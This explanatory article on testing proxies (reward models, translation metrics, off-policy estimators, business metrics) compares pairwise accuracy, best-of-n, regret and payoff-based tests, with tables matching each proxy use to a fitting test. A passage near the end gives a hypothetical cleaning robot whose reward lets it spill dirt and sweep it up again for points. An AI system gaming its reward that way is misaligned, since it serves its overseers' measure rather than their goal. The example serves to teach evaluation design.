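The test has only 495 questions, so the 2-point difference between the first two models is about 10 questions and could easily be chance. The 4.6-point difference between the other two is more convincing but not conclusive.

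Such reversals are possible because pairwise accuracy doesn't show whether the errors fall on the same prompts. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can adapt to what a particular user wants. Each prompt has one suitable answer, which is paired with each of three unsuitable ones, and the best reward model orders about 70% of the pairs correctly. Its best-of-4 accuracy, the share of prompts on which it scores the suitable answer highest, would be 10% if it made at most one error per prompt and 70% if it got all three pairs wrong whenever it made an error. The actual figure is about 49%.

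Provenzano's simulation shows a clearer conflict because the correct ranking is known. A method that mildly corrects for noise ordered 85% of all pairs of metrics correctly, compared with 82% for the plain correlation between a metric and profit. But the plain correlation found 67% of the true top five metrics, compared with 52% for the corrected method, and its top-five regret was less than a third as large.

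Measures that use only the top of the ranking discard most of it, so they need more questions to give a stable result, and that result may not hold for a larger n. Best-of-n accuracy also gives the same score to a pick that is almost as good as the best answer and to a terrible one, while regret distinguishes between them.

### Single answers or whole systems

A metric that is barely better than chance at identifying the better of two translations may still be good at identifying the better of two translation systems. Suppose system A is truly 1 point better than system B on average, and the metric's scores for individual translations have independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 points. A single translation from A would outscore one from B only 51% of the time, but A's average score over 2,000 sentences would be higher than B's 94% of the time, because averaging cancels most of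 the noise.

A bias towards one system doesn't average out. If the metric also gives system B an unearned 2 points on every sentence, A gets the higher average only 6% of the time. Testing on more sentences would make the wrong ranking even more likely.

In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) recommend pairwise system accuracy for metrics used to choose between systems. This is the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as human ratings. They tested metrics on 2.3 million human judgements of 4,380 systems and concluded that relying only on BLEU, an older metric that counts matching word sequences, had led to bad decisions about which systems to deploy.

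A proxy that ranks whole systems accurately still needs to be tested on single answers. Best-of-n chooses among answers to one prompt, so errors in their scores don't average out before the choice. In Frick and colleagues' study, how well a reward model ranked whole language models hardly predicted the quality of the policy trained with it. Translation researchers test the two abilities separately. The 2024 metrics task at WMT, the field's main conference for comparing systems, used soft pairwise accuracy for systems and tie-calibrated accuracy for single translations.

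### Measuring the regret itself

A tester who knows the candidates' true scores can use the proxy to choose among them and measure how far the choice falls short of the best candidate. Fu and colleagues ask for this shortfall, reported as regret@k, alongside absolute error and rank correlation. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments*, a 2025 paper on learned simulators, still uses these three measures, which can disagree sharply. The table shows results for six off-policy evaluation methods from Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*, averaged over three simulated robot tasks.

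| Method | Normalised error | Rank correlation | Regret@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GALILEO (their own) | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Best DICE variant | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.54 | −0.19 | 0.34 |
| Doubly robust | 0.57 | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| Importance sampling | 0.67 | −0.40 | 0.36 |
| Variational power method | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

Of the six methods, the variational power method has the largest error but the second-lowest regret, while DICE has the second-smallest error and the highest regret. Ranking the methods by error gives a Spearman correlation of only 0.03 with their ranking by regret, compared with 0.66 when they are ranked by rank correlation.

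Six methods on three tasks are too few to settle the question, and Fu and colleagues found a different pattern on a wider set of tasks. One version of fitted Q-evaluation had both the lowest error and the lowest regret@1, but importance sampling and the doubly robust method had better rank correlations. Rank correlation can also understate how useful a proxy is for choosing a policy. On the hardest tasks that Paine and colleagues tried, the value estimates ranked one algorithm's policies poorly, but choosing by them often led to low regret.

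The way a tester calculates error can hide a fault that regret exposes. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to rate robot videos from 1 to 5 for progress on a task, then reworded the task without changing its meaning. When they replaced only single words, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had an average error of about 1 point. But Claude gave the same video both a failing and a passing score in 5% of cases, and Gemini did so in 59%. The error measure misses this because it averages a video's ratings over all the wordings before comparing them with the true score. Ratings of 1 and 5 for a video whose true score is 3 therefore give an error of zero. Among models with similar error, those that contradicted themselves less chose better videos in best-of-n.

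Measuring regret requires true scores for all the candidates, which Fu and colleagues got by running each policy at least 1,000 times. Regret is also noisy, because each set of candidates tests only one choice. A proxy with no information can pick the best policy by luck, and a random shortlist of five out of ten includes the best one half the time. A tester should therefore compare the proxy's regret with that of random choice over many sets.

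Low regret doesn't show what is wrong with a proxy or how well it would work for another decision. Fu and colleagues plotted the estimates against the true values and found that one method gave all policies similar values, while another greatly overestimated poor ones. The second fault would be more dangerous for someone deciding whether a policy is fit to use at all. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that people making that decision may need an absolute measure of the policy's quality to judge the cost and danger of using it.

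### Measuring the payoff of past decisions

Companies seldom know the true scores, but they can check what would have happened if they had followed a proxy in past experiments. Provenzano tests each method of choosing a metric in three steps:

1. Use half of the past experiments to rank the 69 metrics.
2. In each of the other experiments, split the customers into separate groups. If a metric's result in one group would have led the company to launch the change, record the change's effect on profit in another group.
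3. Calculate each metric's average payoff per launch, and check whether the metrics that ranked higher had higher payoffs.

The ranking by plain correlation had a Spearman correlation of 0.249 with the payoffs, compared with 0.124 and 0.126 for the two methods that removed the most shared noise. Measuring decisions and payoffs on the same customers, a careless way to run this test, more than doubled the plain correlation's result to 0.562.

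The choice of candidate metrics also affected the results here. The platform had added 20 of the 69 metrics partly because they correlated well with profit in these same experiments. Without them, the plain correlation's result fell from 0.249 to 0.191.

None of the differences between the plain correlation and the other methods was statistically significant, because a few experiments dominate the data. Provenzano's main evidence is that six of the seven differences were in the direction the simulation predicted.

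Average payoff per launch can also favour the wrong metric. Suppose one metric leads to 5 launches that each add $2 million, and another leads to 40 launches that each add $1 million. The first has the higher payoff per launch, but the second earns $40 million in total instead of $10 million. Provenzano acknowledges that the two criteria can rank metrics differently.

The simulation also shows that testing for bias is not enough. One method's estimates of how well metrics track profit were almost unbiased, with an average error of 0.006, compared with −0.187 for the plain correlation. But the method ordered only 72% of pairs correctly, compared with 82% for the plain correlation, because its estimates had more noise that differed between metrics. Its typical error was also larger, at 0.263 compared with 0.216, so its scores were less accurate overall despite having almost no bias.

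### Testing a reward without training on it

Measuring the outcome directly for a reward model means training a policy with it and seeing how good the policy is. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) objects that this also tests the training, so a good reward model can look bad because training was unstable. Training a policy for every candidate also takes a lot of compute.

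One proposed test uses a series of policies whose true order is known in advance. The data are pairs of recorded behaviours, one preferred to the other. The tester first trains a policy to imitate the rejected behaviour, then improves it in small steps towards the preferred behaviour, saving policies along the way. In theory, each saved policy has a higher true value than the one before. The tester then calculates each policy's average reward under the reward model being tested, and uses Spearman correlation to compare the resulting order with the known one.

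This measure, the policy preference alignment coefficient, tests how well a proxy ranks whole policies, which is the ranking that matters for training. It requires neither the true reward nor any training on the reward model. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change it. Wang and colleagues found that it worked better than existing measures for evaluating reward models in grid worlds and a continuous control task.

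The proof assumes that all the preferred behaviour comes from one expert who acts optimally under the true reward. That may be reasonable for a robot copying a skilled operator, but in most preference data for language models the preferred answer is only the better of two, and both may be poor.

The series also covers only one path from bad behaviour to good. Suppose the policies range from a robot that never cleans to one that cleans every room, and the reward gives 1 point per clean room and 10 points for spilling dirt and sweeping it up again. If none of the policies ever spills dirt, the reward ranks them perfectly and gets the highest possible coefficient. A policy trained on that reward could still learn to spill dirt and sweep it up. The coefficient can therefore rule out a reward that ranks ordinary progress wrongly, but the policies that training produces still need to be tested.

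### Which test fits which use

| Use of the proxy | Test that fits | What a simpler test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Regret of the chosen answer, with the same n and the same answering model | Pairwise accuracy can hide faults at the top of the ranking |
| Making a shortlist of k candidates | Regret@k, compared with a random shortlist | Tau also penalises errors that don't affect the shortlist |
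| Publishing a full ranking | Pairwise accuracy for each size of gap, with a stated rule for ties | A wide spread of candidates raises the overall figure |
| Choosing between whole systems | Pairwise or soft pairwise accuracy on systems | Accuracy on single answers can hide a bias towards one system |
| Training a policy | True reward after trial runs, with on-policy accuracy and reward variance as cheaper checks | Accuracy on a fixed set of answers ignores score gaps and the answers that training produces |
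| Choosing a dataset from small training runs | Decision accuracy, and the true score lost through wrong choices | Forecast error includes shared errors that cancel |
| Choosing a metric for future launches | Payoff in new experiments, with decisions and payoffs measured on different customers | Shared luck makes a metric look better than it is |
| Weighing a gain against a cost | Error in the difference between two candidates' scores | A perfect ranking doesn't show how large the gain is |
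| Checking a candidate against a limit | Absolute error near the limit, and the share of candidates on the wrong side | A perfect ranking can have every score on the wrong side |
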